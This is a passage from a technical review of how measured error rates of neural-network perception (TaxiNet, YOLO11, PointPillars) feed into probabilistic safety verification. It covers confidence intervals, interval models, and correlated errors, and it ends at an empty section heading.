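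Correcting the 211 images hardly changes the accuracy, but it prevents more heading violations than correcting ten times as many of the other images. Correcting the larger group does more to keep the plane on the taxiway. The most useful correction therefore depends on the safety property, and accuracy alone would not have shown the value of correcting the 211.

Badithela and colleagues found a similar conflict in a simulated car that must stop for a pedestrian on the sidewalk and must not stop otherwise. Developers of safety-critical systems often try to maximise recall, the share of real pedestrians that the network detects. This usually lowers precision, the share of reported pedestrians who are really there. Badithela and colleagues calculated that with higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop for nothing, so no setting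 was best for both requirements.

### Other starting points and other controllers

The backward calculation gives a probability for every starting state at once. The chance of a heading violation within two steps is about 4.2% if the plane starts to the right of the line and points right, but about 0.006% if it starts to the left and points left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why TaxiNet handles left headings better. The 0.006% figure is uncertain because it depends on just four images in which TaxiNet mistook a plane left of the line for one on the right.

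The same table also works for a different controller, because it describes only the camera and the network. If the controller ignored the offset and simply turned against the estimated heading, the first right turn from the centred start would have a probability of 0.304 and the second 0.107. The chance of a heading violation within two steps would then be 0.033, more than three times as high as with the real controller. The offset estimate helps because, when it correctly places the plane on the right, the real controller responds to a false "left" heading by going straight instead of turning right. With the network in the loop, engineers would need a new set of runs to compare the two controllers.

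A new controller can still make the table less reliable. Within a class, it may take the plane to positions that the test images rarely covered, and the measured error rates may not apply there.

### Designing a controller from the table

If one table can be used to evaluate any controller, a computer can use it to search for a good controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS. The TaxiNet study started from an earlier version of this work.

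DeepDECS begins with a model of the system that assumes perfect perception. It then adds the network's estimate to the model as a separate variable, with probabilities from the confusion matrix. The true state determines what happens, such as whether a robot collides, but the controller can only use the estimate.

In one example, a robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving object. At each waypoint, a network predicts from the object's position and motion whether the two are on a collision course. The robot can then go ahead, or wait and look again. In the model, there is an 80% chance that an object is nearby and, if so, a 25% chance of a collision course. The designers want at least a 90% chance that the robot finishes without a collision, and they want to balance safety against journey time.

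A robot that never waits collides with a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so it doesn't meet the requirement. Consider instead a controller that waits whenever the network predicts a collision course. If the designers assume that the network is always right, they expect no collisions. In tests on 49,000 samples, however, the network missed 9.5% of collision courses and gave false alarms in 22.4% of the other cases. Each look therefore has three possible results:

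- The robot goes ahead and collides, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.019.
- It goes ahead safely, with a probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.776 = 0.666. Here 0.2 is the chance that no object is nearby, and 0.6 is the chance of an object that is not on a collision course.
- It waits and looks again, with a probability of 0.315.

The robot keeps looking until it goes ahead, so the probability that it eventually collides is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.666), or about 2.8%.

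DeepDECS can also check individual predictions, for example by testing whether the network's confidence, after a statistical correction, is at least 80%. In the tests, 28,843 of the 49,000 samples passed this check. False alarms occurred in 4.8% of the cases that passed and 49.6% of those that didn't, so Calinescu and colleagues measured a separate confusion matrix for each group. If the robot goes ahead only when no object is nearby or when a prediction of "no collision course" passes the check, the chance of a collision falls from 2.8% to about 1.2%, but the robot waits more, averaging about 0.81 waits per waypoint instead of 0.46.

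DeepDECS searches for the best compromises of this kind. With one check there are four situations, one for each combination of prediction and check result. In each, the controller waits with some probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. That gives 14,641 controllers. PRISM evaluates each one, and DeepDECS discards those that break the 0.9 requirement. It keeps each of the rest unless another of them does better on one goal and at least as well on the other.

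In the experiments, the best controllers performed more like those with perfect perception as the researchers added checks. They proved that, in the model, an extra check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore a check that carries no information. They also compared DeepDECS with a method that treats every output of the network as correct, and found that this method's predictions usually differed from what its controllers achieved.

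The best controller depends on the network's error rates, so a different controller may be best after the network changes. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to design a new controller while the system is running, using the updated network's measured errors.

### Tables that depend on distance

In their 2021 work, Badithela and colleagues used the same error rates wherever the car was. In one of their examples, the car approaches a pedestrian at its top speed of ten cells per step and can slow down by only one unit of speed per step. To stop in the right place, it needs nine readings in a row that make it slow down, each with a probability of 12/15, and then a correct reading of "pedestrian", with a probability of 10/15. The chance of success is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, which is a misplaced decimal point.)

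A detector's error rates change as the car gets closer to an object. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis, therefore divides the labelled objects by distance and builds a confusion matrix for each ten-metre band. The car's position is already part of the model's state, so at each step the model can use the matrix for the current distance.

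The chapter applies this to PointPillars, a network that detects objects in laser scans, using the public driving dataset nuScenes. The counts give these shares of objects that the network missed entirely:

| Distance | Obstacles missed | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 9.8% | 34.5% |
| 11–20 m | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| 21–30 m | 21.6% | 34.9% |
| 31–40 m | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 41–50 m | 38.4% | No data |
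| All distances | 23.2% | 33.9% |

The network missed obstacles, which include other vehicles, about four times as often in the farthest distance band as in the nearest. Distance made almost no difference to how often it missed pedestrians.

The five-image braking car shows that averaging the miss rate over all distances can either overstate or understate the probability of a crash. Suppose each of the car's five readings comes from a different distance band, and misses are again independent. With the average miss rate for obstacles, the probability of a crash is 0.232⁵, or about 0.00067. With a separate rate for each band, it is about 0.00031. But if the car is so fast that it has to detect the obstacle in one of the first two readings, the average gives a crash probability of 5.4% and the separate rates give 10.9%.

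The table's categories also matter. If three pedestrians stand close together, a standard table treats each detection as a separate event, so the chance of detecting all three is low, even though the car only needs to detect that somebody is there. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* therefore also counts how often the network gets statements such as "there is a pedestrian" right. This can be too generous, because a network that detects a pedestrian behind the car gets the statement right even if it misses one in front. To avoid that, the chapter splits each distance band into patches about as wide as a car and checks the statement in each patch. For the same network, the probability of successfully stopping for a pedestrian was lowest with the standard table, higher with the patches, and highest with the statements without patches.

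Engineers can also use such a model to work out how good a detector has to be. In another example from the chapter, the car must handle a pedestrian correctly with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is its distance from the crosswalk. By solving the model for many detection rates, the researchers found that, for detection rates of at least 60%, the probability of success is at least 1.58 times the detection rate, minus 0.622. Setting this lower limit equal to the requirement gives the detection rate the car needs, about 96% at a distance of one unit and 71% at five.

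## How much margin do measured error rates need?

When engineers put measured error rates into a model of the whole system, the sampling error in those rates carries over into the failure probability and often grows. They can allow for it by calculating a confidence interval for the failure probability or by giving every entry in the model a range. The ranges have to be wider still if the network's error rate varies among positions that share one entry.

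### How sampling error grows

The five-image braking car misses the obstacle in 10% of images. Suppose engineers measured this rate on 200 images, of which the network missed 20. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true miss rate runs from about 6.2% to 15.0%. If misses are independent, the crash probability is the miss rate raised to the fifth power, so it could be anywhere from about one in 1.1 million approaches to one in 13,000. A 2.4-fold range in the miss rate therefore becomes a range of about 80-fold in the crash probability.

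If a crash takes k misses, a small relative error in the miss rate becomes about k times as large in the crash probability. For example, a miss rate that is 1% too low (9.9% instead of 10%) makes the five-image crash probability about 5% too low. If the car crashed only after ten misses in a row, the same 200 images would leave the crash probability uncertain by a factor of more than 6,000.

More images help a great deal:

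| Images | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate | Highest crash probability divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 6.2% to 15.0% | About 80 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 8.7% to 11.4% | About 4 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 9.6% to 10.4% | About 1.5 |

Because a safety claim relies only on the upper end of the interval, the engineers can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. The 200 images then give upper limits of 14.2% for the miss rate and 0.000058 for the crash probability. This crash limit is still almost six times the 0.00001 they would report if they treated the 10% miss rate as exact.

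Treating an estimate as exact can also lead to a bad design. In *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (2015), Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues studied a network of wireless sensors whose designers choose the time between rounds of communication. A longer gap saves energy in normal operation but uses more at start-up. Both amounts depended on one unknown probability, which they estimated from 1,000 simulated observations. Gaps of 6 to 20 seconds seemed to meet both energy limits when they used the estimate alone, but only gaps of 8 to 14 seconds did when they used a 99% confidence interval.

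### A confidence interval for the failure probability

The same researchers developed a method called FACT, which turns the counts behind a Markov chain into a confidence interval for the final result. Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, describe a program that carries it out in four steps:

1. The program solves the model with symbols in place of the unknown probabilities, which gives a formula for the failure probability. For the five-image car with miss rate q, the formula is q⁵.
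2. It calculates intervals for the unknown probabilities from the counts. Different rows of the table come from different images, so their sampling errors are independent. If the formula uses r rows and the engineers want 95% confidence overall, each row gets a confidence level of 0.95^(1/r), which is about 97.5% for two rows.
3. It finds the smallest and largest values of the formula when every probability stays within its interval and every row adds up to 1. These two values are the ends of the final interval.
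4. If the engineers ask for it, the program tries other ways of dividing the confidence among the rows and keeps the one that gives the narrowest final interval.

The guarantee follows from the third step because, if every interval contains its true probability, the true failure probability must lie between the formula's smallest and largest values.

The fourth step, which the program leaves off by default, narrowed the final interval by up to 14% in the researchers' case studies. It weakens the guarantee, because the proof assumes that engineers fix the division of the confidence in advance, but this step chooses one after looking at the data. The 2015 paper's formula for the individual intervals also has the form of the unsound Wilson interval, but engineers can replace it with a sound one without changing the rest of the method.

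The two-step TaxiNet calculation gives an example of such a margin. It used eight entries of the error tables and put the probability of two right turns in a row at 0.98%. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and a 5% chance of error divided equally among the eight entries, the range is about 0.7% to 1.4%. This is much narrower than the braking car's range because Boeing supplied thousands of images and the violation takes only two wrong turns. The entry that contributes most to the width is the 211 of 1,972 right headings that TaxiNet classified as left.

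When Păsăreanu and colleagues ran FACT on TaxiNet, it produced no results within two hours for more than three movements of the plane, whereas PRISM, using single probabilities, analysed 29 movements in less than a tenth of a second. They got that far with FACT only by leaving out every error that never occurred in the images, such as a left heading read as right. In the one case where they could compare, leaving these errors out cut the time from 141 seconds to 6 and hardly changed the interval. When one of the probabilities was about one in a million, FACT's intervals should have widened as the confidence level rose but did not do so consistently. The researchers suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers.

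The result is inconclusive when the final interval contains the limit that the system has to meet. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a web server that must succeed at least 92% of the time, when the data only show a success rate between 76% and 98%. The paper's tool, VERACITY, chooses which component to test next based on how strongly the result depends on each one and how much each test costs. By the same reasoning, TaxiNet's developers would gain more from labelling new images in which the plane points right than from adding to the 7,035 in which it points straight ahead.

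### Interval models

Engineers can avoid FACT's long formulas by putting the intervals directly into the model. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to calculate an interval for every transition probability, ensure that all the intervals are correct at once with the stated confidence, and solve the resulting interval model.

For the second part, engineers use a union bound, which divides the permitted error among the intervals, as with the cells of the Racetrack maps. TaxiNet's two tables have 34 entries, so each interval may have a 0.05/34 chance of missing its true value. That requires intervals at about the 99.85% level, which are roughly 1.6 times as wide as 95% intervals. The width grows slowly with the number of entries, and even 1,000 entries would need intervals only about twice as wide as 95% intervals. An error that never occurred in the data also gets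 an interval. TaxiNet classified none of 2,101 left headings as right, and the upper limit for that error rate is about 0.34%.

The choice of interval also matters. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use measured perception errors to build a "shield", a program that blocks actions that might be unsafe. They chose Clopper-Pearson over Wilson intervals because the union bound only works if every interval is sound. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also combines Clopper-Pearson intervals with a union bound.

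Scarbro and Mangal point out that the union bound is itself conservative, because the probabilities in a row must sum to 1. If the network gives one answer more often, it must give the others less often. This constraint can also narrow the ranges. Suppose the data put the detection rate between 65% and 95% and the miss rate between 10% and 30%. The two rates must sum to 100%, so the detection rate must be between 70% and 90%.

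To solve an interval model, the computer works backwards as it did for TaxiNet, but it chooses the worst allowed probabilities at every step. Suppose a state has three possible next states:

| Next state | Probability of moving there | Later probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% to 20% | 50% |
| B | 20% to 40% | 10% |
| C | 50% to 70% | 0% |

The computer first gives each state its lowest probability. These add up to 80%. It then gives the remaining 20% to the most dangerous states. A reaches its maximum after ten percentage points, so B gets the other ten. The worst case is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 13%. Giving the remaining 20% to C instead produces the best case, 7%.

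This calculation can be more pessimistic than FACT, because it can use a different value from the same range at each step. Suppose a system fails if its network misses the object in one image and detects it in the next, and the miss rate q is between 40% and 60%. FACT uses one value of q throughout, so the failure probability q(1 − q) is at most 0.25. An interval model can use a miss rate of 60% for the first image and 40% for the second, which gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36. Scarbro and Mangal deliberately allow the rate to change from step to step, partly so that the guarantee still holds if it does and partly because this makes the calculation easier. The two methods give the same result for the five-image car, because a higher miss rate is worse in every image.

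### Error rates that vary within a bin

More images do not remove every error from the table. In the artificial detector that Cleaveland and colleagues used, the probability of detecting the obstacle is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. A table with one entry for that ten-metre band would give an average of about 50%. As the engineers added images, the interval around 50% would shrink until it excluded the true probability at most distances in the band.

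This can make the model too optimistic if the car takes most of its images in the farther part of the band. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) built an interval model of a small car that must climb a hill. They used a Clopper-Pearson interval for each estimate in each bin but made no allowance for variation inside a bin. Their printed algorithm also divides the permitted error only among the 11 possible estimates in a bin. A union bound for the whole model would have to divide it among the 1,073 bins as well.

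Cleaveland and colleagues developed a method that allows for both sampling error and variation within a bin. For the braking car, it works like this:

1. The engineers collect images at known distances and record whether the network detected the obstacle. They divide the distances into bins, which can have equal widths or equal numbers of images.
2. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. If they want confidence 1 − α in the final result and there are |S| bins, each interval gets confidence 1 − α/|S|. With 20 bins and 95% confidence overall, that is 99.75% per bin.
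3. They fit a logistic regression to all the data. This is an S-shaped curve that estimates the detection probability at every distance. In each bin, they subtract the curve's lowest value from its highest to get a margin δ, and widen the interval from [low, high] to [low − δ, high + δ].
4. They combine these ranges with a model of the controller and the car. That model also divides distance and speed into cells, so it may not determine exactly which cell the car reaches next, and it leaves every possibility open as nondeterminism. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of safety over all the ranges and all the open choices.

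Cleaveland and colleagues tried using the logistic curve's own confidence interval instead of bins, but it did not contain the true detection probabilities often enough. The interval describes the uncertainty about which S-shaped curve fits best, but a real detector's performance may not follow an S-shaped curve. Their method uses the curve only to estimate how much the detection probability changes within a bin, and takes the overall level from the counts.

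### What the theorem requires

The theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues says that the probability of safety for the real system lies between the two values that PRISM calculates:

P_min ≤ P(safe) ≤ P_max

This statement holds with confidence at least 1 − α by the union bound, although the printed theorem omits the confidence level. The main condition is that, in each bin, δ is at least the true difference between the highest and lowest detection probabilities.

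The proof starts with a single bin. At its stated confidence level, the Clopper-Pearson interval contains the average detection probability of the bin's data. No true probability in the bin differs from that average by more than δ, so the widened interval contains the true probability at every distance in the bin. This holds even if the controller takes the car to a part of the bin with few test images. If the same is true of all the bins, and the model of the controller and the car is conservative, the interval model allows every step of the real system. The proof also assumes that each detection is a fresh random draw whose probability depends only on the car's current state.

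The condition on δ is hard to check because the true detection probabilities are unknown. A detector might work well at most distances but fail around 12 metres, where the obstacle no longer fits in the picture. A logistic curve in one variable can only rise or only fall, so the fitted curve would smooth over this dip, and δ would be too small for a bin that contained both good and bad distances. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the condition largely held in their case studies, but they leave studying it theoretically to future work.

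### Small bins and large bins

The ranges are wide when bins are very small or very large. Small bins each contain few images and have to meet a higher confidence level. δ is larger for large bins because the detection probability changes more within each bin.

The artificial detector can show the size of both effects. Suppose engineers have 5,000 images spread evenly over 50 metres and want 95% confidence overall. Around 35 metres, the detector finds the obstacle in half the images:

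| Bin width | Images per bin | Clopper-Pearson interval | Margin δ, in percentage points | Widened range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 50 | 26% to 74% | 1.2 | 25% to 75% |
| 2 m | 200 | 39% to 61% | 5.0 | 34% to 66% |
| 10 m | 1,000 | 46% to 54% | 24.5 | 21% to 79% |

The two-metre bins give the narrowest range. In the ten-metre bin, the true detection probability varies only between 38% and 62%, so the widened range is more than twice as wide as necessary. The method adds the full margin on both sides because the average could lie anywhere between the lowest and highest probabilities. However, smaller bins give the model more states, which makes it slower to solve.

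With ten times as many images, the Clopper-Pearson intervals would shrink but δ would stay about the same. The engineers could then use smaller bins and get narrower ranges overall. Without smaller bins, the extra images would hardly help in the ten-metre case, where most of the margin comes from δ.

### A test with a known detector

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested their method on the artificial detector because they knew its true detection probability at every distance. The simulated car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. They compared the range from each model with the fraction of simulated runs that were safe.

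The full method's range contained the observed result at every bin width they tried. Without the widening step, the range contained it only when the bins were very small. A model that used single estimates instead of intervals behaved much like the one without widening, but its ranges were even narrower. (It still gave a range because of the open choices in the model of the car.)

In this test, the confidence interval from the logistic curve gave almost the same results as the true detection probabilities. But the artificial detector follows a logistic curve exactly, so that approach had an advantage. The full method also had an advantage, because its main condition is easiest to meet when the true curve is logistic.

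The researchers also tried smaller margins. With 70% of the calculated δ, the range still contained the observed result, so the full margin was larger than this example needed. However, the theorem supports only the full margin.

### A test against the real network in the loop

The second test compared an error-rate model with the real network in the same system. The network was a version of YOLO11, a widely used object detector, and the obstacle was a red Toyota Prius in the CARLA simulator.

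To measure the error rates, Cleaveland and colleagues drove the simulated car towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres away, which gave them 181,000 data points. They then ran another 500 simulations with the automatic brakes on and the network in the loop, starting the car 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the probability of a crash, or 30% to 38% for the probability of safety.

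They built four models from the first set of runs and checked whether each model's range agreed with the second set:

| Model | Did its range contain the observed result? |
|---|---|
| Full method | Yes, at every bin width |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| Confidence interval from the logistic curve | Not with small bins |
| Single estimates | Never |

In this test, the single estimates gave a wrong answer at every bin width, even though the researchers had a lot of data. With five-metre bins, each bin would contain about 4,300 points, and even after the union bound the interval for its detection probability would extend only two or three percentage points on either side. An engineer could easily conclude that sampling error was negligible and use the estimates without a margin.

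The full method's success is good evidence that its margin can be large enough in practice, but a range can contain the right answer and still be too wide to be useful. A range from 0% to 100% would always pass this test. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their ranges for larger bins as quite conservative and list narrower ranges as a goal for future work. The test also used a car that crashed in two-thirds of its runs, so it does not show how wide the ranges would be for a car that crashes once in 100,000 approaches. The braking-car calculation suggests that those ranges could span several powers of ten.

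The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers measured detection by distance at 6 metres per second and applied the results to a car that started at 20. If hard braking tilts the camera, for example, the network may perform differently at the same distance. The method's margins do not cover such a change, because the intervals and δ both come from the slower runs. The single estimates may have failed because of the change in speed, variation within the bins or sampling error, and the published comparison does not separate these causes. The full method's range may also have been wide enough to allow for a difference that the theorem does not cover. A second set of constant-speed runs at 20 metres per second would have shown whether speed mattered.

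The intervals also treat all 181,000 points as independent, although each run supplied about 360 of them in quick succession, showing the same car from almost the same position.

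## When do error rates per image mislead about a whole run?

The braking car crashes only if the network misses in all five images of an approach. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, that happens in one approach in 100,000. Engineers can confirm the 10% rate on labelled images without learning whether the misses are independent. If misses tend to occur together, the crash probability can be thousands of times higher, even though the 10% rate is correct.

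### Two kinds of obstacle

Suppose the network never detects 5% of obstacles, perhaps because they have an unusual shape, and misses the other 95% in 5.26% of images. The average miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526, which is still 10%, so the confusion matrix looks the same as before. The crash probability is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526⁵ = 0.0500004

or about one approach in 20. That is 5,000 times the figure for independent misses.

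The calculation 0.1⁵ uses a 10% chance of a miss for every image, which is correct only for the first. Half of the obstacles that the network misses in the first image are undetectable, so the chance of a second miss is about 53%. Of the obstacles missed twice, 95% are undetectable, so a third miss is almost certain.

More images would not reveal the problem. The earlier 95% interval from 20,000 images contains the true miss rate, and it gives a crash probability of at most 0.000012 if misses are independent. Because they are not, that bound is too low by a factor of about 4,000. Even if only one obstacle in 1,000 were undetectable and the average miss rate stayed at 10%, the crash probability would be about 0.001, or 100 times what independent misses would give.

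Without assumptions about how misses occur together, a 10% miss rate per image only limits the crash probability to between 0 and 10%. It is 10% if the network always misses either all five images or none, and 0 if it never misses all five.

Dependent errors can also make a system safer than its model. The earlier system fails when a miss is followed by a detection. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 50%, this happens in 25% of pairs of images. If the network always misses half of the objects and never misses the other half, the system never fails.

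With the network in the loop and a simulator that includes the undetectable obstacles in the right proportion, each run has a 5% chance of a crash, and 59 runs have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one. But if the simulator leaves those obstacles out, the car crashes in only about one run in 2.5 million.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they set requirements for a network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a limit on the probability of a miss in each image from a safety objective for an emergency braking system that responds to signs. The system confirms a sign only if it detects it in enough of a series of images. For the five-image car, a limit of one crash in 100,000 approaches would allow a miss rate of 10% if misses were independent. If the network always missed all five images or none, the miss rate would have to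 be below one in 100,000.

### Errors that last

An error can also persist because the scene changes little from one image to the next. A parked van that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a way to detect missed objects while a vehicle is driving, notes that perception failures often develop gradually as something blocks the view or a sensor degrades. Earlier monitors for laser-based detectors judged each frame separately.

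The simplest model of a persistent error is a table with memory, which has one miss rate for images that follow a detection and another for images that follow a miss. Each row below describes a detector that misses 10% of images overall:

| Chance of a miss after a detection | Chance of a miss after a miss | Chance of missing all five images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.00001 |
| 7.8% | 30% | 0.0008 |
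| 5.6% | 50% | 0.006 |
| 1.1% | 90% | 0.066 |

The effect grows with the number of misses that a crash requires. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software keeps track of the vehicle until the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. At a miss rate of 10%, fourteen independent misses in a row have a probability of one in 100 trillion. With the detector in the last row of the table, the probability is about one in 40.

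*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the timing of misses matters to complete driving software. In a simulator, a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, followed another vehicle along a straight road to a red light. The researchers replaced the sensors and detector with a two-state model like the one above, and varied its overall detection rate and the average time before it switched between detecting and missing the vehicle. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

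Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

In another scenario, frequent short interruptions were the greater danger. A pedestrian walked across the car's path, and the model detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes treated the detection as a new person. Apollo then had to restart its estimate of the pedestrian's speed. When this happened in about half the images, Apollo could not predict that the car and the pedestrian would cross paths, and it did not brake. The length of the longest gap therefore measures danger well for a vehicle straight ahead but poorly for a pedestrian crossing from the side.

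### Ten failed checks in a row

Treating images as independent leads to a very small number in the case of TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find rules linking values inside the network to bad estimates, meaning errors of more than one metre or five degrees. One rule covered 755 images, and TaxiNet's estimates were bad on all of them.

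On the main set of 11,108 images, the selected rules rejected 1,983, or 17.9%. The system takes another picture after each rejection and aborts after ten in a row. The model treats each retry as a new random draw, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

The retries all use pictures taken from nearly the same position, in the same light and through the same lens. Suppose that 1% of the time, low sun or dirt on the camera causes the check to reject every picture. The overall rejection rate could still be 17.9%, but the system would abort at least 1% of the time, about 300,000 times as often as the model predicts. Păsăreanu and colleagues took the low probability of aborting as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well, but it mostly reflects the assumption that retries are independent.

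A single rejection rate is also too simple because the rate varies with the plane's heading. According to the published counts, the check rejected 21.3% of images in which the plane pointed straight ahead and only 5.2% of those in which it pointed left. Even if retries were independent, the probability of ten rejections for a plane that points straight ahead would be about 2 in 10 million, six times the overall figure. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

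Repeating the earlier two-step calculation with the error rates for accepted images shows that the check lowers the model's probability of a heading violation from about 0.98% to 0.43%. This assumes that an image accepted after several rejections is as reliable as one accepted at the first attempt. But if bad light caused the rejections, the next accepted image was probably taken in bad light too.

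### Hidden conditions and separate tables

The original TaxiNet model does not include light in its state, although light affects the network's errors. The model therefore cannot represent darkness that lasts for several steps. Watson and colleagues fix this by using separate tables for bright and dark conditions.

The errors differ in direction as well as frequency between dark and bright images. Among the dark images of a plane on the centre-line that pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated "on the line, pointing left" 621 times and gave the correct answer 499 times. Among the bright images, the corresponding counts were 44 and 964. In the dark, the network tends to repeat the same mistake, and the controller responds with repeated right turns. These tables count each combination of offset and heading, so they allow for dependence between the two errors within an image.

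Watson and colleagues define a scenario as a fixed number of steps under one condition, for example 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario they calculate two things for every starting state s: the probability b(s) of a failure during the scenario, and the probability A(s, s′) of finishing it safely in state s′. They can then join two scenarios:

P(failure, starting from s) = b₁(s) + sum of A₁(s, s′) × b₂(s′) over all safe states s′

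The plane either fails in the first scenario, or safely reaches some state s′ and fails from there in the second. Engineers can chain any number of scenarios this way without solving the whole model again.

The researchers also analysed a pooled model that chooses bright or dark afresh at every step, in the proportions of the data set. The table gives the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or exceeds the heading limit within 40 steps. In each column the start is guaranteed only with 90% probability, and the figures assume the worst case for the other 10%:

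| First 20 steps, then next 20 | Starts on the line, pointing straight | Starts near the line, at any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Light chosen afresh at every step | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The pooled figure of 30.7% is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one, but it is a reasonable average over many days. TaxiNet's accuracies, overall and for bright and dark images separately, imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, about 33% of runs would fail.

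The two agree because failures are common in this model. Pooling makes the estimate less accurate when a failure needs several unlikely errors in a row. Suppose the braking car misses 2% of images in bright light and 18% in the dark, and half of its approaches are in the dark. The average miss rate is 10%. The crash probability is about 0.00009, nine times the figure calculated from that average, and almost all the crashes happen in the dark.

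Watson and colleagues also simulated a small self-driving race car with a laser scanner, based on the F1Tenth competition, and made a separate table for each type of track segment (left turn, right turn and straight). From a nearly ideal start, the car's probability of failure was 6.9% on four right turns and 33.8% on four left turns. It was 51.4% on a right turn, two straights and a left turn, although that track has only one left turn. The risk of a segment depends on where the car enters it. The joining formula carries this information from one segment to the next, whereas multiplying one fixed success rate per segment would ignore it.

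If nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, engineers can use a bound that covers every order. They look for a range of starting states from which each scenario fails with a probability of at most ε and, if completed safely, leaves the plane back in the range. The probability of at least one failure in k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet in bright light only, Watson and colleagues found such a range with ε = 0.01, so the probability of at least one failure in ten scenarios is at most 9.6%. When the light may change between scenarios, they used ε = 0.306, and the bound for ten scenarios is 97%, which is valid but too high to be of much practical use.

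Separate tables help only with conditions that the engineers have labelled. Within the dark scenario, the model still draws every image independently, as if the taxiway could be wet in one image and dry in the next. It also allows for sudden changes between bright and dark but not for a gradual sunset. Watson and colleagues list gradual changes as future work, and advise readers to treat the high failure probabilities with caution because the models are so simplified.

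### Situations that the data set rarely contains

A controller can take the system into states that are rare in the test images. TaxiNet's 11,108 test images mostly show a plane near the centre-line, and only 398 show it at the far left of the taxiway and 629 at the far right. TaxiNet placed the plane in the correct offset class in 25% of the far-left images and 36% of the far-right images, compared with 84% of the images taken on the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this is because the developers trained the network mainly on planes that follow the line.

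These are the last positions before the plane leaves the taxiway, so errors there matter a lot. Some of these errors are harmless, because the controller reacts the same way to "left" and "far left". The harmful errors at the far left came from 152 images that TaxiNet placed on the centre-line, and the model's error rate for this part of the taxiway depends on that small group.

The images may also be unrepresentative, even if there are enough of them. A plane that the network is steering usually reaches the edge because of earlier errors, which are more common in the dark, so planes at the edge are in the dark more often than planes on the line. If someone collected the edge images by driving there on purpose in good light, the error rates in the table would be too low for planes that the network steers there.

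*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which one rare error ruins a policy. In the game Frozen Lake, a robot crosses a slippery grid to reach a target without falling into a hole. A network could match an expert's action in every cell except one, where it walks towards a hole. Its accuracy would be almost perfect, but it might do very badly in the game.

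Suppose the robot can stand in 60 cells and the network is wrong in one of them, which gives an accuracy of 98.3%. Under the rules of the game, the robot moves in the direction it chose with a probability of at least 83%, so it nearly always falls in when it reaches the bad cell. With the same accuracy, the robot almost never wins if every route to the target passes through that cell, but the error does no harm if no route goes near it.

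A model that gave the robot a 1.7% chance of a wrong move in every cell would get both cases wrong. The real network makes no errors in 59 of the 60 cells and always makes one in the other. It gives the same output for the same input, so it repeats the error every time the robot returns to that cell.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend statistical model checking to evaluate a trained policy. Their training algorithm also simulates runs with the current network. It finds the states in those runs where the network's output differs too much from an exact calculation, adds them to the training data and retrains the network. They tested this on Pac-Man, where a network learned to estimate which moves are safe. After five rounds of training, Pac-Man survived 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% when the exact calculation chose the moves.

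Engineers can measure error rates on test images collected while the network controls the system. The images then come from the states that the controller reaches, in the conditions that led it there. A data set with mainly failures added is useful for training, but error rates measured on it would be too high.

### How well does a table with memory work?

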